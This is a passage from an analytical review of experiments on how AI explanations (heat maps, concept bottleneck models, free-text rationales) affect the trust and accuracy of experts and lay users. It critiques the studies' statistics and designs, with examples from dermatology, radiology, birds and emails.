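Also, the test statistics for the doctors' X-ray results, 5.78 and 4.5, are the same as those for one of the groups in the monarch and viceroy task, although the average effects there were only 1.25 and 0.95. This looks like a copying error. The effects of alignment were large in every expert group, so the conclusion about experts probably still holds, but the exact p-values for the doctors are doubtful.

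Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but their data barely support this. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant, and it came from doctors looking at butterflies. Students looking at X-rays, a more realistic example of lay people using a medical model, showed no clear response to faithfulness. Han and colleagues also report keeping only lay participants who had misclassified all four images, which someone guessing would do once in 16 attempts. The statistics imply that about 20 doctors remained in the butterfly group, which seems too many for that rule, so the researchers presumably applied a looser one.

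The researchers made the explanations in Adobe Illustrator instead of generating them with a model. This gave them precise control, but real heat maps are often blurry and only partly on target, and alignment may have less influence when it is less obvious. Each task also had only one image per combination, so a difference between two combinations could reflect the particular images used. The pattern for experts was similar in all three tasks, which partly eases this concern.

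The comparison also favoured alignment in one respect, because participants could see a highlighted lung at a glance, whereas the faithfulness score was a number they had just learned about. A plain warning that the explanation was unreliable might have had more effect than the score. Most real systems give users neither a score nor a warning, however, so doctors outside the experiment would have even less reason to discount a familiar explanation.

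### Whether familiar explanations raise trust or odd ones lower it

Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so familiar explanations may have raised trust, or the others may have lowered it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) included such a group in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. Sixty students each reviewed 40 pictures that a simulated classifier had labelled as cats or dogs with 95% or 70% accuracy. Some saw meaningful highlights on the animal's eyes, ears or snout, others saw meaningless highlights on nondescript fur or background trees, and the rest saw none.

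The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right on each of 50 new pictures. Those who had seen meaningless highlights expected fewer right answers than those who had seen meaningful ones (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001). They also gave lower percentage estimates than the group that saw no highlights. Meaningful highlights did not raise either measure above that group's level.

In this task, odd explanations lowered the students' opinion of the classifier, while familiar ones left it unchanged. This is a weaker effect than the view predicts. But anyone can see whether a picture shows a cat, so the students already had good evidence about the classifier's accuracy. Explanations could persuade more when users can't check the answers, as with bail decisions or difficult X-rays.

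Nourani and colleagues point out that a classifier might really use the background. People may therefore underrate an accurate model because its explanations correctly show what it used. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a later paper by the same group, reports an experiment on recognising activities in videos. People who saw poor explanations tended to disagree with the system even when it was right, though they didn't rate its accuracy significantly lower.

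The best evidence against this view comes from *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), which analysed the answers of 286 people who used a classifier to find offensive tweets. Each of the three classifiers highlighted either the four words that most influenced its answer, four random words, or nothing. The table shows average scores on a trust questionnaire.

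| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and no explanation made people trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. Random words lowered trust in the 76% classifier compared with faithful explanations, so people evidently don't accept just anything that looks like a reason. For the other two classifiers, trust was no different with random words than with faithful explanations.

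However, random words are usually neither faithful nor aligned. The experiment didn't include explanations that were sensible but false, and Papenmeier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test them. The participants could also judge the tweets for themselves, so they could easily tell that a classifier was wrong 97% of the time.

Participants' behaviour was less reassuring than their ratings. Each person labelled the same 15 tweets before and after seeing the classifier's answers. When the 97% classifier was wrong, people abandoned a correct answer to follow it in 36% of the possible cases with a faithful explanation, 17% with random words and 6% with no explanation. These figures are imprecise because each person saw only about one such error, but they suggest that a faithful explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

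More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they could still partly tell right answers from wrong ones. But *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as sound explanations.

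### When explanations of the same alert conflict

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. If people read explanations as reports about the model, these disagreements should worry them, because two conflicting accounts of what mattered most can't both be accurate. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed such conflicts to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care.

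The alerts come from a model that predicts up to eight hours in advance that a patient will deteriorate. The clinicians saw one correct alert for each of two patients, along with the top three factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, only one method listed the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm. For the other, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

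The conflicts didn't trouble the clinicians much, as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust to whether the system agreed with their own thinking, and one doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Six said they valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong with the patient.

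These answers support the view that people judge explanations by how well they fit what they already know, but they also make the habit seem less foolish. The nurse treats an explanation as a suggestion about what to check. A suggestion to check the patient's breathing can be useful even if the model relied on blood pressure, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the model with the next patient.

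The interviews can't show what happens when a familiar explanation accompanies a false alarm, since both alerts were correct. The researchers also judged the explanations by whether they named the vital sign that set off the alarm, which tests whether they matched what happened to the patient. A model that predicts the alarm hours earlier may have relied on something else, and a faithful explanation would then have looked wrong.

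### Whether judging by alignment is an error

Researchers often judge explanations by the same standard as these clinicians, which they call plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 tested whether the explanations resembled human ones, making this the most common of 12 criteria.

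It is a mistake to choose between explanation methods by how well their explanations match human reasoning. A well-known demonstration used a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. If one method highlights the snow and another highlights the wolf, a test of alignment favours the method that highlights the wolf, although the other has correctly found the flaw. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that such tests penalise faithful explanations of models that don't reason as people do.

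Some papers still defend plausibility as a standard. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists agreement with human expectations as a property explanations should have. Jin and colleagues reply that implausible explanations can also be easy to understand. The wolf classifier supports their point, since anyone can understand that it relies on snow.

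When deciding whether to trust a model, however, a doctor is right to use expertise to notice that it relies on the wrong things, and to distrust it for that reason. The argument goes back at least to *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a popular explanation method called LIME. The paper simulated users who discounted any feature they considered untrustworthy, and found that LIME helped these users decide which predictions to trust. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) adds that clinicians can use an explanation's plausibility to find errors only if the explanation is faithful to the model.

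A familiar explanation is evidence that a model is sound only if flawed models are less likely to produce one. Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw, and faithful explanations look odd for 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. A doctor who sees an odd explanation should then put the chance of a flaw at 67%, and one who sees a familiar explanation should put it at about 5%. If an explanation method instead produces familiar explanations for 90% of models whether or not they are flawed, the chance stays at 20% whatever the doctor sees, though a familiar explanation may be just as reassuring.

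Jin and colleagues object to plausibility even when explanations are reasonably faithful. A model can look at the right part of a lung and still misread it, so a familiar, faithful explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis. They call such explanations misleading, and expect users who discover enough of them to lose trust in the whole system. This is a good argument against treating alignment as proof that an answer is right, but it doesn't show that alignment is worthless as evidence about the model. They would accept plausibility as an intermediate measure if researchers made sure that explanations looked more plausible when the model's decisions were better.

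An explanation that conflicts with domain knowledge may or may not indicate a fault in the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a model that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner. A doctor would be right to distrust it, since the shortcut may fail at another hospital. But a model could also rely on a real sign of disease that doctors don't yet know about, and its explanations would look just as strange at first. So it makes sense to investigate an explanation that is faithful but odd.

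### When users can rely on alignment

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people can identify a flawed model from its explanations. They trained some models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. About 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some participants about the possible irrelevant signals.

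| Median recommendation for flawed models | Not told of possible signals | Told |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less enthusiastic about the flawed models, but people rejected the models only if they knew about the signals and saw an explanation that used named concepts. Checking alignment therefore worked best for people who already suspected the problem.

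Explanations can fail to reveal a model's flaw in ordinary cases. If a model responds to a hospital tag, its explanations for images without the tag may look normal. The heat maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that didn't use it, so a user could reject a sound model.

The result for named concepts is encouraging for explanations grounded in domain knowledge, but the method could detect reliance on a tag only if "tag" was among the concepts tested. A dermatologist's list of melanoma signs does not include purple ink. If a system's explanations can use only approved terms, they will look aligned with domain knowledge whatever the model does, so checking them will not reveal misalignment. The list of terms would have to include known shortcuts as well as medical signs.

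Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, doubt that anyone can meet the condition of faithfulness for opaque models. If a surrogate matched a model completely, they argue, people could simply read the model and wouldn't need the surrogate. Any surrogate that people do need is therefore unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. The argument works against complete descriptions, but users rarely need one. To find out whether a bail model uses race directly, it is enough to change the race in its input and see whether the answer changes. (This test would miss a model that uses a defendant's address as a substitute for race.)

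The condition is easiest to meet when the model is a short list of rules, as the bail model was. The rules are then a faithful explanation, and the students who saw them had little difficulty rejecting the model. For an opaque model, someone with access to it can test particular explanations. Papenmeier and colleagues deleted everything except the four highlighted words from each tweet, and the classifiers still gave the same answer at least 97% of the time. With four random words they did so 72% to 77% of the time, so a result of 75% would have meant little. Even 97% shows only that the highlighted words were enough to produce the answer, since other words in the tweet might have been enough too.

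Free-text explanations are harder to rely on. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19% to 32% of the clinical concepts that language models cited had driven their answers, depending on the type of concept. The condition is also unlikely to hold when the company that supplies the explanations benefits from hiding a flaw and nobody else can test the model.

A doctor looking at a screen can't run these tests and has to rely on someone else to report the results. The experts in the experiment by Han and colleagues had such a report, a score near zero, and a familiar highlight still raised their trust by about a point. It may be safer for hospitals to withhold explanations that fail a faithfulness test than to show them with a warning.

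## The case that domain concepts help only when users can check them

A concept bottleneck model lets users partly test an explanation themselves, when they would usually have to rely on somebody else. They can change a concept that looks wrong and see whether the model's answer changes too. On this view, familiar concepts are useful mainly because people can compare them with the case in front of them and correct mistakes.

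### From a photograph to a corrected answer

One of the models that Bogani and colleagues built for their experiments tells two similar birds apart, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Like the melanoma system, it predicts the signs first and the diagnosis second. It has six concepts, three pointing to each species, and works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the photograph into six concept scores, from −1 (clearly absent) to 1 (clearly present). The screen displays a blue box for each concept the model detected and a grey box for each one it didn't.
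2. A simple formula multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
3. The user compares the boxes with the photograph and clicks on any that look wrong. Clicking a grey box sets its score to 1, and clicking a blue box sets it to −1.
4. The formula runs again with the new scores. The network does not run again, so the other scores stay the same.

Researchers call the user's change an intervention. Suppose the photograph is of a Savannah sparrow and the network misses its striped chest. The scores below are invented. To keep the sums easy, each Savannah concept has a weight of 1 and each Le Conte's concept has a weight of −1.

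| Concept | Points to | Model's score | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | Le Conte's | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warm-coloured chest | Le Conte's | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Plain sides | Le Conte's | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Crested head | Savannah | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| White throat | Savannah | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Striped chest | Savannah | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability of Savannah | | 38% | 73% |

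The last row comes from the standard formula for turning a total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

At 38%, the model's answer is Le Conte's sparrow. The user sees stripes in the photograph and clicks the grey box, and the answer changes to Savannah sparrow. The user has now learned that the model's answer for this bird depended on the stripes. An unchanged answer would also have been informative.

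The boxes don't show how strong each score is. If the eyebrow had scored 0.05 instead of 0.6, the total would have been 0.05 and the model would have answered Savannah (51%) with the same boxes on the screen. Bogani and colleagues warned their participants that this could happen. But a correction always counts as certain, so a mistaken click has as much effect as a correct one.

### Two experiments with 705 people

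Bogani and colleagues ran one experiment on sparrows with 342 people and another on emails with 363. In the email task, people decided whether a message was legitimate or fraudulent, and the model's six concepts included time pressure, a request for a reply and encouragement to open an attachment. The researchers expected people to be familiar with emails but to find these concepts a little vague, and the reverse for sparrows.

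The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions: no support, the model's label only, the label with fixed concepts, or the label with concepts that people could edit. (Late in the sparrow experiment, they had to assign new recruits to particular groups instead of at random, because many people without support had failed the attention checks. The results were the same without these recruits.) Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The model classified eight of the ten correctly.

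| Participants' accuracy | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from the label. In the email experiment, all three groups with AI support did better than the group without it, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. In the sparrow experiment, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but neither did significantly better than the label-only group. Someone who followed the model every time would have scored 80%, only about three points below the best groups.

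On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). Judging from the overall figures, both groups accepted about 87% of the model's right answers. Fixed concepts seem to have reduced overreliance without making people reject more good advice. The group with editable concepts fell between the two and didn't differ significantly from either.

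This didn't happen with sparrows. When the model was right, people's accuracy was 85% with the label alone and 90% with fixed concepts. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about 55% with the label and 50% with fixed concepts, estimated from the overall figures. Rounding makes these two estimates imprecise, and the difference between them isn't significant, but there is no sign that fixed concepts helped people spot the model's mistakes. People with editable concepts got 60% of these birds right, which isn't significantly better either.

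### Does editing help?

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (36% with emails and 35% with sparrows). The others mostly used the feature as intended. In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Editing concepts was associated with higher accuracy for sparrows but not for emails. People classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited, the editable group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, and its advantage over the label-only group became barely significant (p = 0.049).

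That comparison is no longer a fair experiment, because people who click on boxes are probably more careful than people who don't, and the label-only group still included its careless members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the result, because excluding non-editors from the email experiment didn't produce a comparable improvement. Their tables make this reply less convincing. Removing the non-editors raised the group's odds of a right answer, relative to people without support, by about 36% for sparrows and about 24% for emails. The email gain is smaller, but it is in the direction we would expect from self-selection.

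Better evidence comes from people who edited at least once. Their odds of a right answer were nearly three times as high for sparrows on which they made an edit. The analysis allowed for differences between participants, so general carefulness can't easily explain the result. But the instructions also asked people to fix the boxes when they agreed with the answer and disagreed with the concepts, so some edits probably just recorded what a person had noticed by looking closely at the bird. To separate the effect of looking from that of editing, researchers could ask another group to mark the wrong concepts without letting the model recompute its answer.

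The models also differed in how much corrections could improve them. Setting all six concepts to the dataset's labels raised the sparrow model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, but correct labels raised the email model's accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%. This could explain much of the difference between the two experiments, regardless of what people thought of the concepts.

### What happened to trust

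Neither fixed nor editable concepts significantly changed people's overall trust in the model (p = 0.19 for emails and 0.08 for sparrows). People who had edited concepts gave lower ratings than the label-only group to one of eight statements, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user". Their median rating was 3.5 out of 7 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group. This difference involves only one statement and a self-selected group, but it appeared in both experiments.

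The statement was true. The model got 80% of the items right, while people working alone got 76% and 73%. A fall in trust might be healthy, since these people had seen the model's mistakes, but seeing wrong concepts may also have led them to underrate a model that was still more accurate than they were.

An exploratory analysis of the sparrow experiment fits this interpretation. People tended to reject the model's correct answers more often when more of the displayed concepts were wrong, but only when they couldn't edit the concepts. The difference between the trends with and without editing was just significant (p = 0.042), although neither trend was significant on its own and no bird had more than two wrong concepts. If the pattern is real, people are less likely to reject a correct answer because of a wrong concept when they can fix the concept.

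Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to identify, and people interact with them. This is sensible advice, but two experiments can't establish it. The tasks differed at once in familiarity, clarity and how much the models could gain from corrections. The clearest protection against wrong answers also came from fixed concepts in the email task, where people knew the material, the concepts were vague and that group couldn't edit them.

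### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested editable concepts on experts. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about 70% of the photographs. All 12 could edit the concepts with sliders, and seven did.

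Furby and colleagues report that experts who made no edits agreed with the model 81% of the time, more than its accuracy justified, while those who edited had agreed with its original answer only 66% of the time. They conclude that editing helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy. But the paper's figures compare photographs, not two groups of experts. The experts agreed with the model on 72 of the 88 photographs where they made no edits, and had agreed with its original answer on 21 of the 32 where they edited something.

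An expert who doubts the model's diagnosis has a good reason to start moving the sliders, so the lower agreement on the edited photographs may have led to the editing rather than resulted from it. The model's 70% accuracy is for all ten photographs and could have been quite different on the edited ones, so its closeness to the 66% may be a coincidence.

Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose from 66% to 78% after editing. They counted an expert as agreeing if the final diagnosis matched any answer the model had given before, during or after the edits. There were only two possible diagnoses, so any expert whose edits flipped the model's answer was counted as agreeing, and part of the increase was automatic. Agreement with the model's last answer was still 66%.

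A study of twelve people can show very little about accuracy. The seven who edited averaged 78.6% accuracy, and the five who didn't averaged 78.0%. If the paper's margins of error are correct, the true difference could be anything from about 11 points in favour of not editing to 12 points in favour of editing. Two people made almost 60 of the 93 edits, so the results on editing depend heavily on their habits. The experiment does show that busy specialists can use such an interface, although some won't.

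In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total in the player's hand. Some people had an accurate model and others had one that often misread aces and sevens. Showing the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the inaccurate one, and the combined improvement was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Letting people edit the concepts brought no significant further gain.

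Players agreed with the model more in games where they edited (87%, against 77% in other games). Since their accuracy didn't clearly improve, Furby and colleagues warn that editing can lead to overtrust. But the measure counts agreement with any version of the model's answer, which again makes agreement easier to reach. Before the edits, agreement was 77% in both sets of games. The warning is plausible, since people may well trust an answer they helped to produce, but this evidence for it is weak.

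People's edits often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's answers more accurate. Only 14 of the dermatology experts' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than a person would. An expert may spend time correcting "plaque" when that concept has little effect on the diagnosis, and the screen doesn't show which corrections matter.

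### How many concepts people will check

The standard bird dataset used for these models comes with 112 concepts per photograph, and few people would check them all. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how people cope with smaller numbers. They recruited 125 people online, showed them photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, and asked them to tick the concepts present. A program added up the weights of the ticked concepts for four kinds of scene, and people then guessed which kind the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each kind of scene instead of concepts.

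| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's output predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

When given eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those in the photograph. With 32, they missed over 40% and took nearly three times as long. The last row gives the scores for the predictions that followed from people's ticks. The researchers had chosen photographs for which the correct ticks always led to the model's answer, so a perfect observer would have scored 100%. People scored about 64% because they made mistakes in recognising ordinary objects like lamps and cushions. Concepts were barely better than example images, which took less time.

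Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people to choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, after telling them that longer ones matched the model's output more often. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32. But that limit is based on what people said they would accept, and recognition was already clearly worse with 16 concepts than with 8. Fewer than ten concepts seems safer for a display that people are supposed to check. Bogani and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using six.

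A model restricted to six concepts may have too little information for a harder task. Six were enough to separate two sparrow species, but would probably not be enough to separate 200. Dermatologists would presumably recognise the signs of melanoma better than online workers recognise cushions, though dermatologists disagree about those signs quite often.

### When the concepts are wrong or vague

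Checking a concept assumes that the name shown to users describes the feature the model learned. In the sparrow experiment it sometimes didn't. Bogani and colleagues trained their model on the dataset's label "brown crown", which refers to the colour of the top of the bird's head, but displayed it as "crested head" and told people to look for a small tuft of raised feathers. A label about the nape, the back of the neck, became "warm-coloured eyebrow". They had changed the names to make them easier to understand, but a person who looked for a tuft and clicked accordingly was judging a different feature from the one the network had learned.

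The labels are also unreliable. The bird dataset assigns concepts to a whole species, so a bird photographed from behind is still labelled as having a striped chest, although Bogani and colleagues avoided such photographs in the experiment. When two of the researchers labelled the test items by hand, they initially agreed on 90% of the concepts for the birds and 74% for the emails. Since even the people who designed the study disagreed on about a quarter of the email concepts, a participant who changes a label may be giving another opinion rather than correcting an error.

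A model can have high overall accuracy and still detect a concept poorly. The email model was right about 92% of messages but found only 7% of those that encouraged the reader to open an attachment. According to the dataset's labels, the sparrow model found 97% of the striped chests, but almost half of the chests it reported as striped had no stripes. Such false reports were its most common error with stripes, the opposite of the error in the worked example.

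Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong concept labels by flipping some of them before training a model to recognise 200 bird species. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the model's species accuracy by 16.6 points. Flipping 40% lowered it from 74.3% to 4.0%, although the model still got 85.4% of individual concepts right, compared with 96.5% before. With 112 concepts per bird, mistakes rose from about 4 per photograph to about 16, enough to confuse one species with another.

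The average also doesn't show that the mistakes are concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, the model got these concepts right only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all in this group. A user who checked a few concepts at random would probably find them correct and conclude that the model was sound.

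User corrections can't fully repair such a model, because the second step has also learned from bad labels. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, but the one trained with 40% of labels flipped reached only 53.1%. It had learned to give almost no weight to some of the most informative features. Models trained on bad labels were also more sensitive to mistaken corrections, which users sometimes make.

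Flipping 40% of labels is extreme, since flipping half of them would leave no information. The effect was also much smaller on a dataset of animals, where flipping 30% of labels caused a drop of 9.4 points. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different training method made models much more resistant to random errors. But real errors are often not random. If one annotator calls most moles "melanoma simulators", a model can learn that habit perfectly, and resistance to random errors won't remove it.

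### Hidden information in the scores

A concept score can contain extra information, called leakage, even when the concept labels are correct. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent. A model that used only the presence or absence of the concepts could do no better than 50%, but theirs reached 69%.

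It could do this because the scores were graded. A 9 looks a bit like a 4, so it might get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than a 0 does, even though both scores are close to zero. The second step can learn to use such small differences to separate odd digits from even ones. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept detector before introducing the odd-or-even task, so the leakage didn't come from training the detector on that task. A user would have seen "not a 4, not a 5" every time and had nothing to correct.

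Leakage makes the concept shown to users different from what the model uses. Users can then no longer read the score as the probability that the concept is present, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Leakage can also make a correct edit harmful. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model has learned to encode hints of this in the grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade also removes the hints, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to grade.

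They also show that ordinary tests can miss the problem. Two of their models, trained on simple computer-generated shapes, detected every concept and gave the right answer every time. The researchers then replaced the concept scores with the true yes-or-no values, as a user with perfect knowledge would. One model was as accurate as its second step could be. The other fell 67 points short because it had relied on the exact size of the scores, which the corrections erased. The models' designs differed only in how much weight the training gave to getting the concepts right.

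Developers can avoid most of this problem by training the two steps separately and passing only yes or no between them. That design has no leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition. Bogani and colleagues came fairly close to it, since they trained their formula on yes-or-no labels, so it could not learn a hidden code. Their results may therefore be better than users would get from a model whose two steps were trained together, where edits could fail to have the intended effect.

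*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage need not be eliminated, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must either use information from outside the list or make more mistakes. The paper calls leakage benign if the model still responds properly to corrections. To keep leakage benign, it proposes training models to be accurate when all their concepts are set to their true values.

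This is a good answer to the worry that corrections will backfire, and it may be enough for a user who only wants the right answer. It helps less with checking. Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak, so a user who edits a concept and sees a sensible change can't conclude that the displayed concepts were the whole reason for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its answers, leaky or not. An incomplete list can't capture the whole task, but a model without leakage at least makes its mistakes for reasons the user can see. With the biopsy model, a doctor could notice that the list leaves out whether the cancer has spread, and give the recommendation less weight. If the model has picked up hints of spread anyway, the doctor can't tell how much less weight to give it.

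## Whether expertise protects users from a convincing wrong explanation

A doctor might notice that a cancer model's list of concepts leaves out whether the disease has spread, but a patient probably wouldn't. This suggests that explanations are safest with experts, who can check each stated reason against the case. For example, a dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and disagree.

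Expertise could also make people easier to persuade. Experts have firm ideas about what a good reason sounds like, so they may accept an explanation because it matches their training. Lay people lack that training, so they can't check the explanation, but they also can't be persuaded by it in this way. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, for example, a familiar highlight raised experts' trust in a model even when the highlight's faithfulness score was close to zero, but had no clear effect on lay people's trust.

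These two arguments are about different errors. Knowing dermatology helps a doctor notice when an explanation is wrong about the case, but helps little when the explanation is wrong about the model. A doctor could therefore be good at rejecting wrong diagnoses and still be too willing to recommend a flawed model.

### How lay people responded

Xu and colleagues ran the largest experiment on errors about the case, comparing 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. They released a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main figures for lay people as the preprint.

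The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of support:

- the model's answer and its confidence
- the answer with a heat map
- the answer with three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the answer with a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V

Lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole, and the model was right about ten of them. About half of the participants diagnosed each photograph alone before seeing the model's answer, and the rest saw the answer from the start. The changes in accuracy come only from the first group, roughly 78 people for each kind of support, because the others gave no unaided answer to compare with.

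Lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Answer only | Heat map | Similar images | GPT-4V text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

The text helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, but the answer alone accounted for about two thirds of both effects. Adding the text increased the gain by about 5 points and the loss by about 6.5, and neither increase was significant on its own (p = 0.18 and 0.11). The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with the text (p = 0.032), so the text probably made people follow the model more.

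Lay people benefited overall because the model was right five times out of six. If they reacted the same way to a weaker model, all four kinds of support would stop helping once its accuracy fell to a little over 60%. The text would be worse than the bare answer if accuracy fell below about 58%.

Lay people also seemed unable to tell good text explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they would help with a diagnosis. When the model was right, even the low-rated explanations raised accuracy about 9 points more than similar images did and about 11 points more than heat maps did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This may be partly because a vague reason is harder to contradict by looking at the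 photograph.

### How physicians responded

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed in up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The model was correct about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

| Change in the accuracy of the first diagnosis, in points | Answer only | Heat map | Similar images | GPT-4V text |
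|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |
| Difference between right and wrong advice | 34.9 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 22.1 |

When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points with any kind of support, and none of these changes was significant, so the second row is roughly how much they gained when the model was right. They did best with the answer alone and worst with the text, the reverse of the order for lay people. But only about 19 physicians per kind of support had diagnosed first, so the 8-point difference between the text and the answer alone could easily be chance. By contrast, dermatologists in the eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues gained 2.8 points from explanations.

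The text did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with it (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This held even when the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians thought harder about the case because they were wary of the text.

They conclude that physicians resisted the model's mistakes, and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". Xu tells Zewe that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. This is a plausible account of the difference, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it.

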